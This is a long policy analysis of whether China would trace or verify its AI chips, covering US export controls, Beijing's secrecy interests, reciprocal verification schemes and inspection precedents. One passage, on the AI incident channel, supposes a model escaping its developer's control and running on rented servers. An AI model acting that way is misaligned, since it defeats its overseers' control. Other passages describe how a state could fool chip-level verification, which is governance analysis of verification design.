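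The later H200 purchases don't fit this explanation well. If Americans could locate or stop an H20, they could presumably do the same to an H200. Yet officials let selected companies buy the H200, and the conditions that journalists have reported concern training and the lack of a Chinese substitute, not backdoors. The two policies aren't strictly inconsistent, because a government can keep a suspect chip out of its ministries and still let Alibaba take the risk. But allowing the purchases suggests that officials thought the danger was manageable.

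The projects that Reuters found are weak evidence of whether the Cyberspace Administration believed its own warning. A local government that orders Nvidia chips may disagree with the regulator, or may want the chips more than it fears the risk.

The case for leverage rests mainly on timing. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on the H20. But there is also an innocent explanation. Cotton's bill was less than three months old, and while Washington was blocking the H20, Chinese officials had little reason to question new purchases of it.

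It is more suspicious that the Cyberspace Administration doesn't appear to have published any finding on whether the H20 has a backdoor. A regulator with proof would have had good reasons to publish it, since it would have embarrassed Washington and sent customers to Huawei. An open accusation is more useful in a negotiation than a closed case because officials can revive or drop it as they like. But regulators everywhere leave enquiries unfinished, and Chinese regulators often don't publish their results.

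Suspicion of foreign control probably explains why the regulator complained about tracking in particular. The trade dispute and the wish to protect Chinese chipmakers may explain why it complained in public that week. This is an inference, because the regulator mentioned only the security of Chinese users in its statement. The H20 affair is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would refuse to trace Chinese chips.

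### A Chinese chip that its maker can locate

If Huawei sold Ascend AI chips that answered timing checks from Huawei servers in several Chinese cities, and a provincial power company bought 500 of them, Huawei could estimate where each chip was. American lawmakers want roughly the same capability from Nvidia.

The chip would probably comply with the association's standard. The standard recommends the certificate that makes the chip's answers trustworthy. Its ban on interfaces that bypass the chip's protections concerns access to memory, and a timing reply reveals only how far away the chip might be. The standard never mentions locating chips remotely, so it doesn't count that as a safeguard either.

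The rules on updates would even strengthen Huawei's position. A compliant chip must reject software from an unverified source and block a return to an earlier version. These are sensible defences against hackers, but if Huawei added the location check in an update, the power company couldn't remove it by reinstalling the old software. It would have to refuse the update and go without any security fixes that came with it.

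The drafters could have closed this gap. Guangxi Power Grid and China Mobile, which both took part in the drafting, run infrastructure that a remote shutdown could cripple. They may have trusted Chinese makers, thought that contracts would deal with the problem, or lost the argument to the chipmakers who also took part, but the finished text doesn't show which.

The "secure and reliable" evaluation could encourage or discourage chip tracking. Evaluators consider how a maker supports its products throughout their lives, and a maker that can find its chips can also deliver repairs and spot stolen ones. But one of the two evaluation centres specialises in protecting state secrets, and its staff are unlikely to welcome chips that respond to messages from outside the building.

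Regulators are most likely to treat the feature as a flaw during a formal cybersecurity review. SESEC's *China's Cybersecurity Review System* (2025) describes these reviews as a way to prevent national security risks that arise when organisations buy or use network products. The first risk reviewers must consider is that someone could use the product to illegally control, disrupt or damage critical infrastructure. Chinese companies are not exempt, and the Cyberspace Administration put the ride-hailing firm Didi under review in 2021.

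Reviewers would have a precedent for treating remote features as dangerous, although it concerns a foreign company. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a review of Intel's products and accused Intel of using remote management as a cover for monitoring users. Chinese server makers also offer remote management, because operators of large data centres need it, so the association was evidently concerned about who had remote access.

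Whether the chip could be shut down would probably matter more than whether Huawei could locate it. The Cyberspace Administration mentioned both features in its complaint about Nvidia. A power company would face little risk if Huawei knew where its 500 chips were, since the building's address is already on the invoice. But if someone at Huawei, or an intruder in its systems, could stop all 500 during a heatwave, the whole province could be affected, even though the maker is Chinese.

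Consent would also matter. A check that appears in the manual, and that the power company can turn off, resembles the customer-controlled software that Nvidia defends. A secret check would be a backdoor by the Cyberspace Administration's own standards, and Huawei would struggle to explain why it had hidden it. But a check that customers can turn off is useless against resale, because a customer who resells the chips can disable it first.

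The Chinese government could avoid the objection to foreign tracking by requiring the tracking feature and keeping the readings on its own servers. The power company could then no longer object that a supplier was watching it, and security reviewers would be unlikely to call the feature a flaw if the state required it. No Chinese rule described here does this. Such a rule also wouldn't work at sites that handle state secrets, because Chinese law keeps their networks off the internet, so the timing messages couldn't reach the chips.

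## Reasons to keep Chinese chips hard to trace from abroad

Even if the Chinese government kept all tracking data on its own servers, it would still be creating a record of who owns the country's AI chips. That record would be useful to American officials, because some of the owners already risk penalties under US rules.

### The American warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, warned companies everywhere that using certain Huawei chips could break American law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The warning covers any chip from a company headquartered in China that exceeds an American performance threshold, so it probably applies to the newer 950 too.

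The United States claims control over a foreign chip if its designers used certain American software, or if its factory used equipment derived from American technology. On this view, Huawei needed an American licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS presumes that neither company obtained a licence, which would mean that Huawei's Ascend chips were produced in violation of American export rules.

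General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows about the violation to buy, use, store, transport, finance or service such a product. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. BIS put the whole industry on notice by announcing that a violation was highly probable. The owners of a data centre in Brazil that installs a 910C can no longer plead ignorance, and they risk fines, the loss of American supplies or even prison. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, including by taking it apart.

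Lawyers differ on how broadly the warning applies. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets it as barring both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing the chips. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, says BIS officials have told industry groups that even updating software that supports an Ascend chip would count as servicing it. He finds the legal basis for such a broad reading unclear.

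China's commerce ministry responded in May 2025 by warning that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might break China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational that owns Ascend chips could therefore get into trouble with Washington for using them and with Beijing for giving them up, so it would be safest if nobody could tell which chips it had.

### Dies from TSMC and the addresses of buyers

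BIS has a stronger case against an Ascend if TSMC made its dies, because a US trade blacklist restricts Huawei from receiving goods made with American technology. The 2024 teardown of a 910B found a TSMC die. For a chip made entirely in China, the agency has to infer that someone used American technology without permission.

The Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose chip matched the one in Huawei's 910B, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies that matched this design and probably reached Huawei.

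Many Ascends now in use probably contain these dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would need roughly 2 million dies, fewer than TSMC made. SMIC also made dies in those years, so the owner of a particular 910C may not know where its dies came from. If Huawei kept a record linking each chip's identity to the origin of its dies, investigators who obtained the record could find out.

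A location record would add the buyer's address. BIS has used a similar list before: after Russia invaded Ukraine, it published the details of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of American controls, eventually naming hundreds. Anyone who serviced a listed plane could then be liable. Lichtenbaum sees the same logic in the Ascend guidance, but there BIS named only chip models. It could name individual planes because aircraft have registration numbers and usually broadcast their positions in flight. An Ascend chip in a rack can't be identified or located this way unless its maker gives it a device identity and a location check.

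Such a list would matter most for little-known buyers. If Malaysia builds its national AI project on the 910C, BIS will learn of it from news reports. A computing centre in Gansu with no foreign business has little to fear from an American penalty, even if BIS knows its address. The buyers at risk are mainly smaller foreign ones and Chinese companies that need American suppliers, banks or customers.

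So far, the large penalties in this area have been against Huawei's suppliers. Seagate, for example, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. A company deciding whether to buy Ascends may still not want to be the first customer that BIS punishes as a warning to others.

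### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's newest rule covers who uses a chip over the internet as well as where it is installed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to offer "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

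"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

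To comply with the rule, an operator has to know who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing power that customer uses. Data centres in Malaysia or Brazil will therefore start keeping records that show what Chinese companies rent from them. The rule may even apply to Ascend chips, because BIS puts them in the category that the rule covers.

The rule also tightens the checks chip factories must carry out, in response to the kind of deception the Sophgo case seems to have involved. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that factories can no longer rely on a customer's description of a design's performance. Chinese designers who want to keep using TSMC must now prove what their chips can do, which means telling a foreign company more about those chips.

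Beijing responded within a day. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned chip tracing in these statements. They complained that Washington was interfering in business between China and other countries, although Beijing's suspended rare-earth rules claim similar powers.

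The strong language may be a poor guide to how much damage Beijing expects. The threat came days before Xi and Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The commerce ministry had also attacked American guidance of May 2026 about chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though lawyers quoted in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) regarded it as mostly a clarification of older rules. But both episodes give Chinese companies good reason to worry about any record that connects them to a particular set of chips.

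### Soldiers, spies and missiles

Military users have a reason to avoid tracing. China's law on state secrets covers national defence and the activities of its armed forces, and the number of Ascend chips they use is not public. The notices about Nvidia's H20 were strictest about government and national security uses, which is some indirect evidence that officials treat AI chips as sensitive in this kind of work.

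Leaving military chips out of a tracing system would only partly hide them. If outsiders learned that Huawei had made 1.5 million chips and that 1.44 million of them responded to identity checks, they could infer that the armed forces and intelligence services had at most 60,000. But this estimate would be of little use if 3 percent of all chips failed in a year, because 45,000 of the 60,000 unresponsive chips would then be broken.

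Foreign spies would want a national register of AI chips. In 2014 Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network and copied a list of about 1,400 customers. A register would be more valuable because it would also cover chips from Huawei's rivals and show where buyers had installed them.

In a war, the same register could help an enemy choose targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the American strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI, first with cyberattacks and ultimately with physical attacks on data centres.

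China can't hide its largest sites, whatever it does about tracing. DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia would need about as much electricity as a large city, and satellites can photograph the power lines. A stolen register would help an attacker more with smaller sites, by showing which of many similar buildings held Ascends and which could take over after a strike. A count of the chips in each building would be enough for this, without serial numbers.

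### The bargaining value of uncertainty

Uncertainty about China's chip output could help Beijing in trade talks. If American negotiators believe that Huawei can meet Chinese demand, they have less reason to hold back Nvidia's chips. They can also demand more in exchange for a particular part if they know that Huawei badly needs it.

Chinese leaders have reasons to sound confident about the country's chip industry. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was less worried about advanced chip production and expected China to be more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends taking such predictions seriously. Reliable production figures would make the predictions easier to test.

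But Beijing has revealed some of its weaknesses through its own requests. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, but not to widen access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Patel and colleagues inferred from this that memory was the real bottleneck. A register that recorded each chip's memory would confirm this in detail. About a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

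Outsiders can also learn a lot without Beijing's help. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 Ascends for 2025, published that September, was within 1 percent of IDC's later count. They did less well at forecasting. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026 and dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Epoch AI now expects half of the chips Huawei makes that year to use slower memory. Secrecy therefore seems to protect China's plans better than its past production. Officials may keep output figures quiet to help in negotiations, but this is only an inference, since Huawei has ordinary commercial reasons not to publish them.

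### Who inside China prefers opacity

Huawei probably has the most to lose from a detailed record of parts. Patel and colleagues believe that it uses shell companies to have networking chips made at TSMC, and such routes can close once they are exposed. They also describe suppliers shipping high-bandwidth memory to China attached to chips that didn't work. Patel and colleagues reported this scheme privately in January 2025 and publicly later. They believe it then stopped, because the suppliers' revenue returned to normal. TSMC likewise suspended shipments to Sophgo after the 910B teardown.

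Huawei may want to know where its finished chips are, but it has much less reason to tell anyone where the memory in them came from.

Cloud companies and AI labs may have chips they would rather not declare, and an inspector counting the Ascends in a building would see the Nvidia chips too. CSIS points out that if DeepSeek admitted using H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China, it would be confessing to a breach of American law. This doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its models on H100s, and CSIS also cites strong evidence that it used the weaker H800, as it claimed. Companies that got such chips past Chinese customs would also have reason to hide them from Beijing.

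Local governments report their computing capacity to Beijing, and they can benefit from reporting it inaccurately. Overstating capacity helps a province look advanced or meet a share of the national computing target. A city whose investment company bought restricted Nvidia hardware has a reason to leave that hardware out of its report. Officials who paid for a data centre may also prefer that Beijing not know how little customers use it.

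Chinese officials have admitted to serious misreporting of other statistics. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning province told its legislature that local officials had falsified fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek plans its cluster, admitted that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. No comparable case involving AI chips seems to have become public. Chips are easier to count than industrial output, but an official who wants to inflate a total can still include chips that are broken or haven't arrived.

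### Visible to Beijing or visible to outsiders

These interests concern different audiences. A system can let central government officials in Beijing find out where a chip is and who holds it without letting foreign governments, companies or researchers do the same. Shanghai was aiming for this when it forbade anyone to leak or sell data from the 2025 computing survey.

To separate the two, suppose MIIT created a secret national register of every accelerator in China, with its serial number, owner and building. MIIT would keep the register on computers with no internet connection, and no foreigner would have access to it.

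| Who might object | What they want to hide, and from whom | Would they still object if the register stayed secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies exposed to American penalties | Their Ascends, from BIS | No |
| Huawei | Foreign parts and suppliers, from Washington | Only if the register recorded parts |
| Trade negotiators | Total output, from Washington | No, and they could use the true figure themselves |
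| The armed forces | The size and location of their computing centres, from anyone who doesn't need to know | Yes, unless MIIT left them out |
| Holders of smuggled Nvidia chips | Those chips, from Washington and Chinese customs | Yes |
| Local governments with false figures | Missing or idle capacity, from Beijing | Yes, and more strongly than anyone else |

Beijing could easily deal with the military's objection, because the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to MIIT, and could keep a separate list. The last two groups don't want to be caught, which gives the central government a reason to build the register. They can still delay it or fill it with bad data, because MIIT would depend on them for many of the entries.

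The reasons for secrecy mainly weigh against disclosing information to outsiders, so they leave Beijing fairly free to trace chips at home. Beijing could also use device identity, as long as each chip proves its identity only to servers that Beijing trusts. If a chip proved its identity to anyone who asked, outsiders could identify it no matter how carefully MIIT guarded its list.

Secret records can leak. In 2022 an anonymous hacker offered to sell what looked like Shanghai police records on about a billion people, and reporters phoned some of them and confirmed that their details were correct. A register of 1.5 million AI accelerators would be far smaller, at 300 megabytes if each entry took 200 bytes, so a disloyal official could carry it out on the same kind of USB stick that companies used to submit the 2025 survey. An American spy agency that obtained it would learn in an afternoon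 what might otherwise take years to piece together.

This risk doesn't rule out a register, because much of the information already exists in Huawei's order books and the big cloud companies' lists of their own machines. A register would add to the danger by putting everything in one place and keeping it up to date, and the danger would grow with the amount of detail. A stolen table of chip counts by province would reveal little about individual buyers, but stolen serial numbers, owners and addresses could give BIS a chip equivalent of the aircraft list.

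Beijing could limit the damage by leaving the detailed entries in the provinces and collecting only totals. But those totals would come from the local officials who have the most reason to falsify them, and Beijing would have to send its own inspectors to check.

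## Whether domestic interests make reciprocal features acceptable

With a reciprocal feature, China and another state would each accept the same kind of tracing or verification on their own chips, on equivalent terms. Beijing has good reasons to count its AI chips and to keep the count from foreigners, but it might still show Washington some of the data in exchange for the same data on American chips.

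Equal terms matter to Chinese diplomats. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that reciprocity means neither country stands above the other and each side's concerns get equal treatment, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing the whole relationship rather than chips, but a tracking feature whose data only American officials could read would clearly not meet that definition.

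### Four forms of reciprocity

The two governments could exchange figures, build the same feature but each keep their own keys, let outsiders check, or let each other locate chips directly.

| Form | Who runs it | What it reveals | Chinese goal it serves | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged declarations from national registers | MIIT and an American agency, each for its own country | Chip counts by site or province | Allocation, because Beijing needs an accurate count anyway | Neither side can check the other's figures |
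| Openly designed feature whose keys each state holds | Chipmakers build it, and each government keeps the key list for its own country's chips | A chip's identity, and perhaps its location, to the government with the key list | Export control, and security review of the published design | A government can add keys for chips that don't exist |
| Checks by a third party | Inspectors from an international body or a neutral country | Whether declared chips are where the register puts them | Allocation, by exposing false local figures | Inspectors enter sensitive sites but can't see undeclared ones |
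| Location checks a foreign state can read | Each government's servers query the other country's chips | The rough position and number of chips that answer | Almost none | Foreigners could track Chinese chips, as Beijing complained about the H20 |

Exchanged declarations would be the easiest reciprocal feature to start, since China already collects chip counts. The figures would have some value even if nobody could inspect them. Outside analysts have estimated Huawei's past shipments closely, so a declaration wrong by a third would probably attract attention, though a false figure only 5 percent off would go unnoticed.

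An open design would partly answer the complaint about hidden backdoors, because Chinese evaluators could read all of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a secure processor with an open design that sits beside the accelerator and enforces rules the accelerator's owner has accepted. But publishing the design wouldn't prove that installed chips follow it.

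Who keeps the keys is also a problem. If each government kept them for its own country's brands, the terms would be formally equal, but American officials could query every Nvidia chip in Alibaba's data centres, while Chinese officials would find almost no Ascends to query in the United States. If the country where a chip is installed kept the keys instead, Beijing's objection would mostly disappear, but the feature would lose most of its value to Washington, which wants to find chips that reached China illegally.

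Third-party inspectors could keep the details confidential and report only whether the register was accurate. A November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. It would require states to move their AI chips into declared facilities monitored by the treaty's staff, exempting only very small clusters.

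### From domestic control to foreign proof

The case that China's own interests would lead it to accept a reciprocal feature has four premises:

1. Beijing wants to know where its accelerators are.
2. It wants evidence from the chip, not only paperwork.
3. That evidence could convince a foreigner who distrusts Beijing.
4. Beijing would share it if Washington did the same.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, except that Beijing could share paperwork without having any evidence from the chip. The two sides would then be exchanging declarations.

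#### Knowing where the chips are

The obvious objection to the first premise is that Beijing seems more interested in how many chips the country has, how heavily they are used and who made them. Officials can learn all of that without knowing which building each chip is in.

To get an accurate count, the 2025 survey asked for figures for each facility, and a centre that took public money to install 2,000 Ascends should still have them. Beijing therefore wants to know which building its accelerators are in. It has shown much less interest in Ascends abroad, where Huawei is still trying to win its first customers.

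#### Evidence from the chip

Paperwork and unannounced visits would probably meet Beijing's needs at home. If China had 1,000 AI computing centres, seven two-person teams could inspect them all once a year, with each team visiting three a week. That would cost far less than getting every Chinese chipmaker to install keys and maintain lists of them for a decade. The 2025 association standard is consistent with this view, since it recommends but does not require a certificate backed by secure hardware.

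The best argument for a domestic interest in device identity concerns the provinces, where some officials have reason to exaggerate. They can lie to inspectors from the capital, delay them or win them over with hospitality, but they can't forge a chip's signature without its key. A central government that distrusts its provinces could therefore want device identity for domestic reasons alone.

Beijing could have that reason, but nothing in MIIT's plans suggests it has acted on it. The second premise is a plausible forecast, particularly if a scandal over missing chips embarrassed the ministry, but it doesn't describe current policy.

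#### Convincing a foreigner

The third premise is the weakest, because a system can work well for MIIT and still prove nothing to Washington.

Suppose Beijing declares 10,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Guizhou and lets the United States put a server nearby. The server sends 10,000 random numbers, one after another, and gets a valid signature back for each within 2 milliseconds. The signatures could come from 10,000 Ascend chips, or from one ordinary server loaded with 10,000 secret keys, which could sign just as fast.

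MIIT could use Huawei's key list to check a data centre, because the likely cheat is the manager, who can't get keys for chips that Huawei never made. But if Washington used the list to check China, the likely cheat would be the Chinese government, which could falsify the result by telling Huawei to add as many keys as it liked. Beijing would want to control the list for the same reasons it complained about the H20.

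A harder test would make all 10,000 chips run a demanding calculation at the same moment. One server couldn't do that much work in time, so a correct and punctual result would show that the site had real computing power. But the test would establish only a minimum for China's total computing power. An American official worried about a secret training run wants to know that China doesn't have another 10,000 chips elsewhere, and the test couldn't detect chips that didn't take part.

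Inspectors could deal with invented keys by choosing chips themselves and taking them apart in a laboratory. If one chip in 20 differed from the agreed design, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such chip about 95 percent of the time. At $25,000 each, the 60 chips would cost $1.5 million, which is trivial for a government. But the laboratory would also see who made the dies and the memory, the parts Huawei has most reason to hide from American investigators.

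Inspecting declared chips, however thoroughly, would not reveal undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, in which nothing is missing. To check completeness, the Americans would have to monitor the factories. Suppose, for simplicity, that each Ascend uses one die and that SMIC starts 7.5 million dies in a year. At a yield of 20 percent, Huawei would get 1.5 million chips. If SMIC reported that yield when the true figure was 21 percent, 75,000 chips would be missing from the accounts, nearly half the number DeepSeek plans for its cluster in Inner Mongolia.

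Optimists can reply that verification needn't rely on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND Corporation paper by Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent approaches. Only one uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which record network traffic between the chips or take physical measurements such as power use. The remaining three rely on people and include whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several approaches at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that much of this technology still has to be built and tested.

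Separate devices suit two governments that distrust each other, because both could help build them and neither would have to trust the other's chip factory. But such devices are less connected to China's domestic interests. MIIT doesn't need a jointly built box on each rack to find out whether a data centre in Gansu is idle, so Beijing would be accepting the box for Washington's sake.

Evidence from Chinese chips could convince a distrustful foreigner only if foreigners helped design the feature, watched the factory install the keys and examined chips they chose themselves. A feature that Beijing built for its own use would probably meet none of these conditions.

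#### Sharing it

The United States and China are not in equal positions, which weakens the fourth premise, that an equal exchange would appeal to both. If both governments disclosed everything, they would show that the United States has a much larger stock of chips. China would also reveal its shortage and the names of companies that could face American penalties.

China has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It has declined to join arms-control talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Li Bin, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University, has described how China protected a small nuclear force by keeping its size ambiguous, because an attacker who doesn't know how many missiles exist can't be sure of destroying them all. Officials used to this secrecy may also dislike publishing a count of AI chips, even though chips don't deter anyone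 in this way.

One could reply that China has accepted foreign monitoring before and has recently agreed to talk to Washington about the dangers of AI.

### The AI understandings of 2026

Shortly before Xi's September visit, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). China accepted within days. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the agreement seventh of eight outcomes. The two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting in November.

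The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and has the meeting taking place "by" November. Neither version of this item mentions chips or verification, nor does anything else on the Chinese list. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

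By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. That would be an exchange of know-how, which neither side would have to verify.

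The channel could still give both governments a modest reason to keep good registers. A warning that a model had escaped its developer's control and was running on rented servers would be more useful if it named the data centre to disconnect. MIIT's pool codes might be enough to identify the data centre, and China could name the building without showing anyone the register.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called on the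 two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions, chips or verification.

Two years earlier, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their own accounts. China's 2026 account omits the agreement Bessent described, so the public evidence for it comes from one side. Chinese summaries of summits often leave things out, so the omission doesn't mean that he invented it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

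Chip tracing wouldn't help verify such a promise anyway, because a location check can show which city an accelerator is in, but not whether an officer approved the strike that software running on it recommended.

Trump also said the two leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. These meetings are decent evidence that Beijing will talk to Washington about AI, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would let Americans check anything.

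### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some prominent Chinese experts have gone further than their government. A 2024 statement from the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by AI developers and possibly by other states. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, who chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. A second statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines on dangerous AI behaviour and ways to verify that developers respect them.

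These statements concern what AI models do, and their signatories didn't endorse foreign access to a register of Ascend chips. The scientists also don't decide what the Cyberspace Administration or the army will accept. But they have endorsed the principle that one state might check another's claims about AI, apparently without penalty, which suggests that officials don't regard the idea as off limits.

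### China's record with inspectors and sensors

The closest precedent for a reciprocal chip feature may be the network that detects nuclear explosions. Through it, China has accepted instruments on its own soil whose output other countries can check even if they distrust China. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and agreed to host 11 of the network's 321 monitoring stations, as well as a laboratory. Chinese staff run the stations, which sign their readings cryptographically so that other countries can tell whether anyone has altered them.

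The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty certified its first Chinese station, in Lanzhou, in December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so it isn't in force and nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it. In February 2026, American officials accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test in 2020, which China denied.

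The analogy also breaks down because AI training is harder to detect from abroad than an explosion. An explosion in western China shakes the ground in Kazakhstan, so other countries can use their own stations to catch China in a lie even if Chinese stations send false data or none. A training run in Guizhou produces no seismic signal, and satellites can't count the Ascend chips inside a building.

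Chemical weapons inspections are a closer parallel to chip inspections. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as an original member in 1997, and the treaty's inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. An inspected country can cover sensitive equipment if it shows in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation. Data centre inspectors could work under similar rules, reading the serial numbers on a rack without seeing whose software runs there.

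Most of those visits are to sites that China has declared. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, but no country has ever done so. China's record therefore supports the view that it would let a neutral body check declared chips, but gives little reason to think it would let anyone search for hidden ones.

Chinese officials also remember the 1993 inspection of the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship that Washington accused of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship in the port of Dammam with American experts present and found none. The United States declined to apologise. The search cleared China, so a third party can be useful to the country under suspicion, but the episode also left Beijing with a grievance that Chinese commentators still bring up.

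One programme came closer to the cooperation that an openly designed feature would need. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on arms-control technology and on systems for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated such a system in Beijing. China wanted to keep track of its own plutonium and uranium, much as MIIT might want to keep track of accelerators, and American scientists could help without learning how much China had. The cooperation ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing nuclear secrets. An American engineer who helped Huawei design a tracking feature today would face the same suspicion and might be prosecuted, given how BIS treats work on Ascend chips.

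This record suggests that Beijing is willing to accept monitoring, though slowly and warily. Both monitoring systems were multilateral, covered the United States on the same terms and left China in charge on its own territory. Location checks whose results a foreign state can read have none of these qualities unless that state submits to them too.

### The Chip Security Act

Washington's plans for tracing chips have so far been one-sided. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the bill has since changed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would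 have to help show whether a chip had illegally reached a prohibited destination.

Commerce could choose location checks by network signal, but it could also settle for periodic inspections, which don't require a new chip feature. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds company statements as another option. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or unannounced, so smugglers could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, because spot checks work mostly by surprise. If Commerce chose inspections alone, China would have no new feature in American chips to match.

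The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster may have an interest in making the bill sound easy to comply with, but Nvidia had already announced software in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

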